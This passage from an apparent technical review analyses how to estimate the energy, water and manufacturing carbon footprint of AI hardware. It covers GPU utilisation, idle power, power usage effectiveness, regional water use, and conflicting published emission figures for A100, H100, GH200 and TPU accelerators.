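The electricity used by an unassigned server isn't clearly caused by any particular job, so analysts have to choose how to count it. Falk and colleagues allocate it to the useful hours, while López-Rauhut and colleagues leave it out because they assume other customers were using the spare servers.

If that assumption is wrong and every customer makes it, the idle electricity appears in nobody's footprint. Falk and colleagues' rule prevents this, because the footprints of all the jobs add up to the footprint of the fleet. However, it also assigns a steady training project part of the footprint of spare machines that the operator may be keeping for other customers' busy periods. An estimate for a whole fleet has to include all the idle electricity, so it doesn't require a choice between these methods.

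GPUs can also sit idle during a project's jobs. In jobs lasting two hours or more, Lei and colleagues found that GPUs had no program loaded for 24% of the time assigned to the job, for example while the software was downloading a large model. These periods accounted for only 7% of the jobs' energy, but they count fully towards GPU-hours. Multiplying GPU-hours by the power of a working server therefore greatly overestimates the energy used in these periods. López-Rauhut and colleagues acknowledge that their own power fraction of 95% may similarly be too high for early experiments and debugging.

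### Utilisation in real fleets

For years, the usual reference point for utilisation was data from Meta. *Uncovering Energy-Efficient Practices in Deep Learning Training* (2023) cites Wu and colleagues' finding that a large portion of the company's model experiments used GPUs at only 30–50%. It also reports a load of 40–60% in its own training runs. Both figures describe GPUs already running a job, so they are closer to a duty cycle than to an allocation rate. The Meta figure dates from 2021 or earlier and covers experiments, which engineers tend to optimise less than large production runs.

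More recent measurements cover whole fleets:

| Date | Fleet | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google's TPUs | Average power as a share of rated power | about 17–50% |
| February to March 2026 | 756 GPUs in an academic cluster | Energy as a share of what constant rated power would use | 41.6% |
| February to March 2026 | The same cluster, jobs of two hours or more | Share of assigned time with the GPU active | 61% |

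The Google range follows from Schneider and colleagues' statement that rated power was two to six times the actual average. That range is well below the 76% that the Brookhaven server reached in heavy training, as expected for an average that includes slack periods.

The 41.6% for the academic cluster combines the effects of unassigned hours, waiting and partial load. Multiplying the GPUs' rated power by the hours in the month would have overestimated their energy use by a factor of 2.4. Lei and colleagues do not give an allocation rate, but their data allow a rough estimate. Unassigned GPUs accounted for about 7% of the energy. If each drew 35 W, like the L40S above, they made up about a quarter of all GPU-hours, so the allocation rate would be near 75%. The cluster has six types of GPU with different idle power, so the true rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower.

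In the longer jobs, active work took 61% of the assigned time and 83% of the energy. GPUs sat idle with a program loaded for another 15% of the time, using 10% of the energy. The researchers counted a GPU as idle only if computing and memory activity stayed below 5%, and data transfers below 1 GB per second, for at least five seconds. By that definition, pauses made up 19% of the time that a program was loaded. The share rises to 24% with a one-second minimum and falls to 16% with a ten-second minimum. Half of the pauses lasted nine seconds or less. About 48% came after heavy traffic between the GPU and its host, and 17% after heavy network traffic, which suggests that the programs were often waiting for data.

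Academic clusters run more debugging and short experiments than commercial ones. Restricting the analysis to long jobs removes only some of that difference.

### Training and inference

The academic cluster also ran inference, both in batches and for live users. To test commercial patterns of demand, Lei and colleagues replayed published records of when requests reached services from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Alibaba's Qwen models. They replayed each record for 30 minutes on L40S GPUs running a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the share of time and energy spent idling with a program loaded.

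| Workload | Share of time | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Academic training | 13% | 6% |
| Academic batch inference | 12% | 7% |
| Academic live inference | 61% | 48% |
| Replay: Azure, code | 76% | 65% |
| Replay: OpenAI, chat | 72% | 52% |
| Replay: Azure, chat | 29% | 17% |
| Replay: Qwen, reasoning | 18% | 8% |
| Replay: Qwen, chat | 14% | 7% |

Batch inference resembles training because the work is ready in advance. Live services have to keep the model loaded between bursts of requests so that they can answer quickly. Reasoning requests take longer to process, so the GPU is idle for less of the time, even when requests are far apart.

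The replays do not measure the companies' own fleets. They used one small model on one type of GPU, and they kept the number of GPUs fixed, whereas a real service may switch machines on and off with demand. They also counted every gap between requests as idle time, even gaps shorter than five seconds. But idle time's share of energy ranged from 7% to 65%, which is wide enough to show that no single idle allowance will suit all inference.

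For live inference, the allocation rate is also a poor measure of how much a server is used. A server that holds a model ready all day is 100% allocated, even if it is idle for most of that time. To estimate its energy use, an analyst can either multiply all the allocated hours by the average power over those hours, or calculate the energy used in the busy hours and add the idle energy. Adding idle energy to the first figure would count it twice, because the average already includes it.

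*Sustainable Processing-in-DRAM Integration and Replacement for Transformer Inference Servers*, by Thapa Magar and Thakkar (2026), adds idle energy separately. Citing an earlier source, it estimates that inference servers spend around 40% of their time computing, and it concludes that idle emissions can equal or exceed active ones. At 40%, there are 1.5 idle hours for each active hour, so idle power would have to be at least two-thirds of active power. The A100 model's 21% is far below that. The conclusion is more plausible for a server that has a model loaded and does light work, because its active power is low.

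Two deployments with the same average utilisation can also use very different amounts of energy. Lei and colleagues replayed the Azure code requests on eight GPUs, first spreading them evenly and then concentrating them on fewer GPUs while the others ran at low clock speeds. Average utilisation across the eight barely changed, but concentrating the work cut GPU energy to 56% of the original. However, the time within which 95% of requests were answered rose by 80% with four GPUs carrying the load, and by 93% with two. An operator that promises fast answers may therefore have good reason to accept the idle energy.

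### Comparing chips with different duty cycles

Differences in use can also distort comparisons between generations of hardware. At Google, newer TPUs tend to be busier than older ones, possibly because teams move their work to the new machines. The average duty cycle of the v6e was 47% higher than that of the v4i. Since a busier machine uses less energy idling, anyone making a simple comparison would credit the new chip with savings that come from how Google uses it.

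Schneider and colleagues correct for this with propensity score weighting, a statistical technique for making groups comparable. They sort the five-minute readings from all machines into levels of duty cycle. At each level, they weight each reading by the inverse of its generation's share of the readings. If 30% of the readings at one level come from v4 machines and 70% from v5p machines, each v4 reading gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, and each v5p reading gets 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, so both generations count equally at that level. Repeating this at every level gives the generations the same average duty cycle.

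| Comparison | Reduction in emissions per operation, unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| v6e against v4i | 74% | 66% |
| v5e against v4i | 14% | 14% |
| v5p against v4 | 24% | 16% |

The v5e's duty cycle was only 5% higher than the v4i's, so its result does not change. For the v5p, a third of the apparent improvement disappears.

The weighting adjusts for how often the chips are busy, but not for the kind of work they do. If the v6e also receives work that suits it better, the 66% still includes some of that advantage. Two training jobs that Google ran on both the v5e and the v6e give some support for this, though they are a small sample. Emissions per operation were 41% and 43% lower on the v6e in these jobs, compared with about 61% lower in the weighted fleet data. The researchers suggest that lower idle power in the newer machines could explain part of the gap.

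The weighted figures are right for judging whether a new chip is more efficient. The unweighted figures are better for estimating the footprint of Google's fleet as it actually runs, because the older machines use electricity during their extra idle time.

### Near-full use or 60%?

Falk and colleagues assume an allocation rate of 100% for training clusters. They argue that training is predictable, that scheduling software fills the gaps, and that GPUs are so expensive that operators prioritise keeping them assigned. They do not assume this for inference, because sudden peaks in demand force operators to keep machines in reserve. Even for training, they call 100% a "maximalist approach" and also test 50–85%, the range they consider realistic.

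López-Rauhut and colleagues use 60% and consider 100% unachievable in practice, citing the BLOOM study and Wu and colleagues. But Falk and colleagues report that the BLOOM study assumed 85%, so the main support for 60% is Meta's experience in 2021 or earlier. Neither side has a measured allocation rate from a commercial AI cluster.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing allocation rate with duty cycle. Scarcity and high prices are good reasons to expect that nearly every GPU is reserved, but they are much weaker evidence that the GPUs are computing during the reserved hours. Meta's 30–50% and the academic cluster's 61% describe how much of that reserved time is spent computing. A cluster could be 95% allocated and still have its chips active only 60% of the time.

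The period that the rate covers also matters. A company can plausibly keep a cluster almost fully assigned during a training run of several months, but the calculation needs an average over the hardware's whole life, including installation, repairs, gaps between projects and the years after a better chip has arrived. Google's older TPUs have lower duty cycles than its newer ones, which suggests that use declines with age, although the data compare different generations at one time rather than tracking the same machines over time. For a lifetime average, 100% therefore looks too high even for training, while 60% is possible but poorly supported. The academic cluster's rough figure of 75% lies between them. In the A100 model, lowering the rate from 100% to 60% raises the electricity per useful hour by 14% and the manufacturing impact per useful hour by two-thirds.

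## Power usage effectiveness: the data centre's own energy use

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a data centre needs more electricity to remove that heat and keep the power supply steady. Analysts account for this by multiplying the computing equipment's energy use by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), a measure that the Green Grid, an industry group, introduced in 2007. The running example has a PUE of 1.25, so for each kilowatt-hour the equipment uses, the data centre uses another 0.25 kWh on overhead.

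### How operators measure it

Operators calculate PUE by dividing all the energy that enters the site by the energy that reaches the servers, storage and network switches. The difference between the two amounts is the overhead, which consists mainly of cooling (chillers, pumps and the building's own fans), losses in transformers and battery-backed power supplies, and lighting.

The measured PUE depends on where the second meter sits. A meter at the output of the battery backup counts the electricity lost in cables and transformers on the way to the racks as computing. Metering at the server's inlet instead counts those losses as overhead and gives the same building a higher PUE.

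Operational impact rises linearly with PUE. In the running example, raising PUE from 1.25 to 1.40 increases electricity use by 12%, from 1.35 to 1.51 kWh per GPU-hour in the version with measured server power. Operational emissions rise from 55 g to 62 g of CO2e in France and from 519 g to 581 g in the United States. Manufacturing emissions stay at 32 g, so the French total rises by only 8%.

Overhead isn't strictly proportional to computing. Suppose a site needs 1 MW of overhead at any load, plus 0.1 MW for each megawatt of computing. Its PUE is 1.20 with 10 MW of computing and 1.30 with 5 MW. One more megawatt of computing adds only 0.1 MW of overhead, so a consequential estimate for that megawatt would use a multiplier of 1.10.

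### Annual, design and company-wide values

The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026), distinguishes PUE from several variants, including interim PUE, which covers a shorter period, and designed PUE, which engineers calculate for a planned building.

PUE needs to be measured over a full year because cooling depends on the weather. According to Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, the company's campus in Storey County, Nevada, had a PUE of 1.22 in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.11 in the fourth. The same training run would have needed 10% more electricity in the summer quarter.

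Design PUE values assume a particular climate and load, so the finished buildings could do better or worse. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives a design PUE of 1.08 for its sites in the US state of Georgia in its *Georgia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026). Microsoft reports that its data centres beat their design values in almost every region. But new sites often start with a high PUE, probably because fixed overhead serves few machines at first. In early 2026, Google's London site was at 1.26 and its site in Mesa, Arizona, at 1.22. Google includes a site in its fleet average only once it reaches stable operations.

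Company-wide averages hide large regional differences. AWS's worldwide figure for 2025 is 1.14, but its *Spain Sustainability Fact Sheet* gives 1.06 and its *India Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 1.40 for Mumbai and 1.43 for Hyderabad. A job in Hyderabad therefore uses about 25% more electricity than the company average would imply.

### Current values

The best-known industry average comes from the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory organisation. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked operators for the annual PUE of their data centre and got an average of 1.52 from 644 answers. This average gives facilities of all sizes equal weight. Giving larger facilities proportionally more weight lowers it to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026).

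The large cloud companies publish lower figures. Microsoft's figure covers only data centres that it fully owns and controls and that have run for at least 12 months, which leaves out leased buildings. Amazon's *AWS Cloud* gives a global average for AWS. The figure in Meta's *Data Centers* covers the company's operational sites but dates from 2023. Equinix's *Environmental initiatives* offers a contrast because Equinix rents data-centre space to other companies, a business known as colocation.

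| Source | PUE | Period | What the average covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donnellan and colleagues | 1.52 | 2026 survey | 644 respondents' facilities, equally weighted |
| Donnellan and colleagues | 1.45 | 2026 survey | Respondents' largest data centres |
| Equinix | 1.37 | 2025 | The company's annual average |
| Uptime Institute | 1.36 | 2026 survey | Facilities weighted by size |
| Microsoft | 1.17 | July 2024 to June 2025 | Fully owned sites, running for 12 months |
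| Amazon | 1.14 | 2025 | AWS data centres worldwide |
| Google | 1.09 | 12 months to early 2026 | All large sites in stable operation |
| Meta | 1.09 | 2023 | Operational data centres |

The survey's average PUE fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014, as operators made cheap improvements such as separating hot and cold air. It has barely changed since 2018, when it was 1.58. New data centres are much more efficient, but the old ones stay open, and 27% of respondents work in one that is more than 15 years old.

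The weighting also affects companies' claims about their own efficiency. Google states that it uses about 84% less overhead energy per unit of computing than the industry average, based on an average PUE of 1.56. Compared with the size-weighted average of 1.36, the reduction is 75%.

All of these are voluntary disclosures. Since 2024, the European Union has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy performance, including PUE, to a central database. If enough operators comply, Europe will have an average that doesn't depend on who chooses to answer a survey.

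### Which value to use for AI

The equally weighted average of 1.52 is a poor default for AI because it counts an ageing company server room as much as a new campus full of GPUs. Much AI work runs at "hyperscale" companies, the few that operate very large fleets of their own. For a model that Google trains on its own TPUs, 1.09 is the natural choice.

Hyperscale values don't fit all AI, though. Many AI developers rent servers from smaller cloud companies, and the hyperscale companies also lease space in other firms' buildings. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, an AWS-funded comparison of the 20 largest operators, gives one reason for the gap between the two groups. A company that controls both servers and building can design them together, for example by choosing servers that tolerate warmer air, whereas a landlord has to cool whatever equipment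 its tenants bring.

The most defensible figure is the site's own annual one, if available, followed by the operator's regional figure and then its fleet average. If the operator is unknown, the size-weighted figure of 1.36 is a better guess than 1.52. The running example's 1.25 lies between the hyperscale and colocation figures, and happens to match an estimate for public clouds that Amazon cites from the market research firm IDC.

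| PUE | Electricity per GPU-hour | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 1.18 kWh | 48 g | 452 g |
| 1.17 | 1.26 kWh | 52 g | 486 g |
| 1.25 | 1.35 kWh | 55 g | 519 g |
| 1.36 | 1.47 kWh | 60 g | 564 g |
| 1.52 | 1.64 kWh | 67 g | 631 g |

These results use the measured server power and exclude manufacturing. The highest is 39% above the lowest, but using a plausible PUE for AI of 1.36 instead of 1.09, for example, raises the estimated electricity use by 25%.

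### Server fans and liquid cooling

A server's own fans and power supply draw electricity after the second meter, so PUE counts them as computing. PUE is therefore a misleading guide to liquid cooling, which carries heat away from the chips in pipes and lets the server run with few or no fans.

The table gives an invented example for one server. The server draws 7.8 kW, close to what H100 servers draw in heavy training, and its fans use about 6% of that, the share reported for the Alex cluster.

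| | Air cooling | Liquid cooling, same overhead | Liquid cooling, lower overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other electronics | 7.30 kW | 7.30 kW | 7.30 kW |
| Server fans | 0.50 kW | 0.10 kW | 0.10 kW |
| Counted as computing | 7.80 kW | 7.40 kW | 7.40 kW |
| Data-centre overhead | 1.56 kW | 1.56 kW | 1.30 kW |
| Total | 9.36 kW | 8.96 kW | 8.70 kW |
| PUE | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.18 |

In the middle column, the coolant pumps use as much electricity as the building saves on moving air. Total energy falls by 4%, but PUE gets slightly worse because the saving comes from the computing load. In the last column, total energy falls by 7% and PUE by only 2%.

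An analyst who takes server power and PUE from different places can also get the wrong total. Multiplying the air-cooled server's 7.80 kW by the liquid-cooled site's PUE of 1.21 gives 9.44 kW, about 5% more than the true 8.96 kW, because the estimate includes power for fans that the site doesn't have.

Warmer air can cause the opposite error. Raising the temperature of the air supply reduces the energy used by chillers, but the servers' fans may have to spin faster. PUE then improves even if the fans use all the energy saved. Donnellan and colleagues list temperature settings among the trade-offs that PUE cannot capture.

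It is less clear how much liquid cooling saves in practice. Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary* puts the reduction in mechanical cooling energy at up to 50% during peak cooling. But at a PUE of 1.14, all overhead is only 12% of a site's electricity, so even halving it all year would save 6%, plus whatever the server fans no longer use. A study of US AI servers, *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025), estimates that even the most optimistic adoption of immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a bath of fluid, would cut energy use by about 1.7% by 2030.

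### Idle servers, carbon and manufacturing

PUE does not measure whether the electricity that reaches the computing equipment does useful work. The failed training runs in the Moshi project had the same PUE as the successful ones, and a hall of idle servers can have a very low PUE. Switching idle servers off can even worsen PUE. If the site with 1 MW of fixed overhead turned off 5 of its 10 MW of servers, its total draw would fall from 12 MW to 6.5 MW, but its PUE would rise from 1.20 to 1.30.

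The ratio also leaves out the carbon intensity of the electricity and the manufacturing of chillers, pumps and transformers.

Donnellan and colleagues consider PUE best suited to tracking one site over time or spotting trends in large samples, rather than comparing a few facilities. Analysts can still safely use it to convert computing energy into total energy, provided that the PUE and the computing energy figure are based on the same division between computing and overhead.

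### Water

Cooling a data centre by evaporating water saves electricity because it reduces the need for electric chillers. Operators measure this water use as water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. Some count all the water they withdraw, while others count only what they consume, which is usually less.

At AWS's data centres in Jakarta, PUE fell from 1.40 in 2024 to 1.29 in 2025, while water use rose from 2.75 to 2.85 litres per kilowatt-hour, according to AWS (2026). Other changes at the site could explain both movements, and the two measures sometimes move in the same direction. In Spain, AWS's water use halved from 0.24 to 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour, and PUE fell slightly, from 1.07 to 1.06. In Microsoft's Asia Pacific region, PUE rose from 1.25 to 1.28 and water use rose from 0.03 to 0.25 litres per kilowatt-hour.

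Differences between companies are larger. Amazon reports 0.12 litres of water per kilowatt-hour for AWS in 2025, and TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* gives 1.15 litres for Google. Google therefore uses about one litre more water than AWS for each kilowatt-hour of computing, but 0.05 kWh less electricity. Amazon's figure counts withdrawals, and Google's probably does too.

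Saving electricity also saves water at power plants. The running example implies a little over 2 litres per kilowatt-hour for the US grid. At that rate, saving 0.05 kWh saves only about 0.1 litres, far less than the extra litre used at Google's sites. Jakarta's figures, by contrast, show 0.11 kWh less electricity and only 0.10 litres more water on site. If its power plants consumed as much water per kilowatt-hour as American ones, total water consumption would have fallen.

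### Climate and location

Xiao and colleagues estimated PUE and on-site water use for each US state. Their estimates of both are higher for southern states such as Florida than for northern states such as Washington, because hot, humid weather leaves fewer hours when outside air can provide cooling. Nationally, infrastructure uses 11% of AI data centres' energy, equivalent to a PUE of about 1.12.

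These state values come from a model that combines statistics with the physics of cooling. Operators do not publish the details of their cooling systems, so Xiao and colleagues calculated values for best and worst practice in each state and used the average. Best practice would lower PUE by just over 7% and on-site water use by more than 85%. In the model, the changes that save water, such as using outside air more often, also reduce total energy use by nearly 7%.

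Real sites differ from the simple north–south pattern. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) lists electricity and water withdrawals by location, and the last column is calculated from these figures.

| Location | Electricity | Water withdrawn | Litres per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 954 GWh | 981 million litres | 1.03 |
| Quincy, Washington | 1,382 GWh | 1,292 million litres | 0.94 |
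| San Antonio, Texas | 1,441 GWh | 420 million litres | 0.29 |
| East Wenatchee, Washington | 300 GWh | 51 million litres | 0.17 |
| Boydton, Virginia | 3,114 GWh | 362 million litres | 0.12 |
| Dublin, Ireland | 1,309 GWh | 18 million litres | 0.01 |

The ratios are slightly lower than a true WUE because they divide by the site's whole electricity use. Phoenix withdraws about 75 times as much water per kilowatt-hour as Dublin, which fits the climate explanation. But Quincy, in a northern state, comes close to Phoenix. It withdraws more than five times as much per kilowatt-hour as East Wenatchee, in the same part of Washington, so cooling design evidently matters a great deal within a single climate. The type of water also matters. At Quincy, 74% is recycled or otherwise undrinkable, which eases the pressure on local drinking supplies.

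PUE depends on the operator as well as the weather. Google's two sites in tropical Singapore average 1.12 and 1.14, not far above its 1.10 in Finland, while AWS's figures are 1.29 in Jakarta and 1.09 in Stockholm. A state or country average is therefore a weak substitute for a site's own figure.

### Counting overhead twice or not at all

Whether an estimate needs PUE, and what else it needs, depends on where somebody measured the power.

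| Power measured at | Already includes | Still to add |
|---|---|---|
| The GPUs' own sensors | GPUs only | Rest of the server, cluster overhead, PUE |
| The server's inlet | Fans, memory, power-supply losses | Cluster overhead, PUE |
| The supply to the whole cluster | Shared storage and network | PUE |
| The building's main meter | Cooling and all other overhead | Nothing |

The most serious mistake is to multiply a building-level figure by PUE again. In the running example, that would turn 1.35 kWh per GPU-hour into 1.69, a 25% overestimate. This is easy to do with a figure such as "a 100 MW data centre", which may refer to the computing equipment or to the whole site.

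Omissions are harder to spot. Shared switches and storage count as computing equipment, so PUE does not cover them. An analyst who applies PUE but skips the cluster overhead factor gets 1.22 kWh, which is 10% too low. PUE also doesn't make up for the server components that the narrow formula in *LLaMA* leaves out.

Liquid-cooled racks make it harder to separate the energy used by computing equipment from overhead. The pumps that circulate the coolant may be inside the rack and draw on its power supply, or they may be elsewhere in the building. An estimate counts the pumps' energy twice if the manufacturer includes it in the rack's power and the operator includes it in the overhead, and omits it if neither does.

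## The impact of making accelerators and the servers around them

The running example assigns 679 kg of CO2e to each GPU for manufacturing, or 5.43 tonnes for the whole server. The GPU itself accounts for 270 kg of the 679 kg, and the rest comes from memory, storage, power supplies and other parts. Both amounts come from models, because chip factories publish very little about individual products. Estimates for the GPU itself, an H100, range from 164 kg to 270 kg.

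### From silicon wafer to finished card

Chipmakers produce many copies of a chip on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut the wafer up. Manufacturing emissions come mainly from the factory's electricity and from fluorinated gases, which warm the climate far more per tonne than CO2. According to Schneider and colleagues, electricity accounts for about half of the reported emissions of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips.

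Analysts express these emissions in kilograms of CO2e per square centimetre of wafer. The rate depends on the manufacturing process. Falk and colleagues note that processes with finer features, such as the A100's 7-nanometre process, need more steps and more energy for the same area. The basic calculation is:

Chip impact = (chip area + wasted area) × impact per square centimetre

Waste comes from incomplete chips at the wafer's round edge, from the saw cuts and from defects. Defects affect large chips most, because a single speck of dust can ruin the whole chip. Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2026), in *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a report for the French environment agency ADEME, estimated these losses with Murphy's model, a standard formula for the share of chips that have no defect:

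Yield = ((1 − e^(−*a* × *d*)) ÷ (*a* × *d*))²

Here *a* is the chip's area in square centimetres and *d* is the number of defects per square centimetre, set at 0.1. Under this formula, Nvidia's small L4 chip, at 2.94 cm², has a yield of 75%, and the H100, at 8.14 cm², has a yield of 47%. The H100 is 2.8 times as large as the L4, but its lower yield means that each working chip needs 4.4 times as much wafer, even before edge and cutting losses. The formula probably overstates the waste, since makers can sell some imperfect chips after switching off the damaged parts.

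AI accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked beside the main chip. The area visible from above is only a fraction of the stack's total silicon area, so an analyst has to know or assume the number of layers, or estimate the silicon area from the memory's capacity. The finished card also has a circuit board, voltage regulators, a casing and usually a heatsink.

Lees-Perasso and colleagues attribute 105 kg of the A100 card's 126 kg to the main chip and its memory. The circuit board adds 8 kg, the voltage regulators 7 kg, the heatsink 5 kg and the casing 1 kg.

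### Four kinds of evidence

An area-based model needs only published specifications, so it can cover cards that nobody has taken apart. Lees-Perasso and colleagues built one from their results for eight cards. It assigns 4.32 kg of CO2e to each square centimetre of GPU wafer, 3.45 kg to each square centimetre of memory wafer and 5.7 kg to each kilogram of heatsink. The GPU rate is an average over processes from 16 nanometres down to about 5, so the model cannot show whether a newer process has a higher impact. Lees-Perasso and colleagues also warn that current databases account for a chip's area but not its growing number of layers.

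Falk and colleagues took apart an A100 card to find out what it contained. They dissolved the packaging of its smaller chips in hot sulphuric acid and measured the silicon inside with a calliper. They ground up most of the other parts, burned off the plastic at 500°C, dissolved the remaining powder in acids and identified the metals from the light that each element emits when heated. A teardown cannot measure how much energy or gas the factory used, or how many chips it threw away, so for those figures the researchers relied on NegaOctet, a commercial database of the impacts of digital equipment. This helps explain why the chemical analysis changed the carbon result by less than 2% but raised the estimated depletion of minerals and metals by 33%.

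Companies that design chips know more about how they are made than outsiders do. Google knows the size of its TPU chips, what share of them are usable, which countries its suppliers make them in and how much of the fluorinated gas the factories destroy. Schneider and colleagues entered these details into IMEC.netzero, a tool from the Belgian research centre IMEC that simulates chip production step by step. They also collected data from the suppliers of heatsinks and other cooling parts. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because many inputs are confidential, including the chip sizes of the three newest TPUs.

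In 2025, Nvidia published a product carbon footprint for the HGX H100, a board with eight H100 GPUs that manufacturers build into servers. The footprint is 1,312 kg of CO2 equivalent per board, or 164 kg per GPU. According to Falk and colleagues, Nvidia used suppliers' data on the materials and production energy of critical components but disclosed few of its assumptions. The footprint covers only greenhouse gases.

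### Results and their boundaries

| Hardware | Source | CO2e per accelerator | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Falk and colleagues | 128 kg | Card, cradle-to-gate |
| A100 | Lees-Perasso and colleagues | 142 kg | Card, with air delivery and disposal |
| H100 | Nvidia | 164 kg | Card and a share of the common board, cradle-to-gate |
| H100 | Lees-Perasso and colleagues | 235 kg | Card, cradle-to-gate, from the area-based model |
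| H100 | López-Rauhut and colleagues | 270 kg | Card, with delivery |
| GH200 | Lees-Perasso and colleagues | 286 kg | GPU, processor and memory, without heatsink, cradle-to-gate |
| TPU v5e | Schneider and colleagues | 238 kg | TPU and a share of its tray, with transport |
| TPU v5p | Schneider and colleagues | 585 kg | TPU and a share of its tray, with transport |

ADEME's report extends the work of Falk and colleagues, shares two authors with it and uses the same teardown. The two A100 results are therefore not independent, and their agreement does not confirm the factory data behind them.

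### Why the H100 figures differ

The 270 kg CO2e that López-Rauhut and colleagues use matches the sum of two items in ADEME's report: 235 kg for manufacturing and 35 kg for delivery, almost all of it by air from Shenzhen to Paris. Delivery therefore explains a third of the gap between 270 kg and Nvidia's 164 kg. It is also the easiest part to change, because in ADEME's data air freight causes about 160 times as much CO2e as sea freight for the same weight and distance.

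The other 71 kg comes from manufacturing. Nvidia's figures in the next table are calculated from the percentages that Falk and colleagues report for the HGX H100. The totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| Part | Nvidia | ADEME model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chip and other chips | 41 kg | 122 kg | +81 kg |
| High-bandwidth memory | 69 kg | 81 kg | +12 kg |
| Heatsink and other cooling parts | 30 kg | 5 kg | −24 kg |
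| Boards, casing, assembly and the rest | 25 kg | 28 kg | +3 kg |
| Total | 164 kg | 235 kg | +71 kg |

The two estimates differ by more for the main chip than they do in total. The choice of database could explain much of the chip difference, since Lees-Perasso and colleagues report that IMEC's database gives the A100's chip half the climate impact that NegaOctet does. Halving the 122 kg in the table would bring their H100 total down to 174 kg, close to Nvidia's figure. They suspect that Nvidia used IMEC's data, although Falk and colleagues name two other databases, ecoinvent and Sphera. Nvidia's cooling figure may be higher because it includes parts that serve the whole board.

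ADEME's results for the GH200 raise another doubt about the 235 kg. The GH200 contains the same H100 chip, but its component table lists 83 kg for the chip, compared with 122 kg in the H100 calculation. The table lists 23 kg for the memory, compared with 81 kg for the H100, even though the GH200 has slightly more memory. Using the GH200's values for these two parts would reduce the H100's total from 235 kg to about 139 kg, which is below Nvidia's figure.

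The report does not explain this difference, but the areas of silicon suggest possible reasons. At the model's average rates, the H100's 122 kg for the main chip corresponds to 28 cm² of wafer, and the GH200's 83 kg to 19 cm². The 47% yield alone implies 17 cm², so the H100 calculation must assume far larger losses at the edges and cuts, or some other kind of waste. For the memory, the H100's 81 kg corresponds to 23 cm² of silicon, and the GH200's 23 kg to less than 7 cm². The six memory stacks beside the A100's main chip cover 5.2 cm² seen from above, so the GH200 figure may count little more than one layer of each stack.

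Even 23 cm² may be too low. López-Rauhut and colleagues list a density of 1.65 GB per square centimetre for the H100's memory, which implies 48 cm² for 80 GB. At the rate they apply to ordinary server memory, that much silicon would cause 107 kg of emissions. Memory is therefore a major uncertainty in any estimate for a recent accelerator, and 23 kg looks implausibly low.

The evidence supports a range of roughly 140 to 235 kg for the H100 card, excluding delivery. Nvidia has the best access to its suppliers, which is a reason to take its estimate of 164 kg seriously, but it also has an interest in a low result and did not publish enough for anyone to check the figure.

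### ADEME's conflicting ranges

The summary of ADEME's report gives a range of 60 to 150 kg for the cards it covers, while the main text and conclusion give 60 to 320 kg. The individual results explain the difference.

| Card | Area of the GPU chip | Manufacturing | With delivery and disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 294 mm² | 58 kg | 61 kg |
| P100 | 610 mm² | 65 kg | 87 kg |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 471 mm² | 73 kg | 96 kg |
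| RTX A4500 | 628 mm² | 100 kg | 124 kg |
| A100 SXM | 826 mm² | 126 kg | 142 kg |
| Titan RTX | 754 mm² | 123 kg | 145 kg |
| A100 PCIe | 826 mm² | 121 kg | 149 kg |
| GH200 | 814 mm² | 286 kg | 318 kg |

The lower range fits every card except the GH200. Lees-Perasso and colleagues do not say why the summary leaves it out. They may have added the GH200 after writing the summary, or considered it too different to belong in the same range. It combines a GPU with Nvidia's Grace processor and that processor's memory. The processor and its memory account for 121 kg, and without them the card's manufacturing impact would be about 164 kg. This matches Nvidia's H100 figure only by coincidence, since it excludes a heatsink and includes a circuit board that also serves the processor.

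An analyst who needs a figure for the GH200 should therefore use 286 or 318 kg, depending on the boundary, and should not add a separate processor and its memory to the server's footprint.

The detailed data contain two other inconsistencies. The component table for the A100 PCIe, the version that plugs into a standard slot, repeats the values for the GTX 1080 Ti and adds up to 73 kg instead of 121 kg. Delivery emissions are 13 kg for the A100 SXM, which weighs 1.5 kg, but 27 kg for the PCIe version, which weighs 1.3 kg and travels nearly the same distance. The report evidently uses different emission rates for air freight. At the higher rate, delivering the A100 SXM would emit about 32 kg, and the card's total would rise from 142 kg to about 160 kg.

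### Why Google's figures are higher

Google's TPUs have higher published manufacturing figures than most of the GPUs, even though Schneider and colleagues used the IMEC data that gave the A100's chip the lower result. Part of the difference is that they count transport to the data centre and the tray that holds the TPUs.

In the detailed calculation published for the v5e, a tray with four TPUs causes 747 kg of manufacturing emissions, or 187 kg per TPU. Transport brings this to 238 kg per TPU. The TPU chips and their cooling make up 62% of the tray's manufacturing emissions, about 116 kg per TPU. That is close to the 110 kg for the A100's chip, memory and heatsink. Most of the remaining difference between the two accelerators comes from the tray and transport.

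The v5p's 585 kg figure uses the same boundary, but the v5p has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory, six times as much as the v5e. It has three times as much memory as the older v4, but emissions from making that memory were 95% higher, because newer memory fits more data into each square centimetre. Scaling the v4's memory emissions in proportion to capacity would therefore have overestimated the v5p's. Emissions from making the main chip rose by 70% between the v4 and the v5p.

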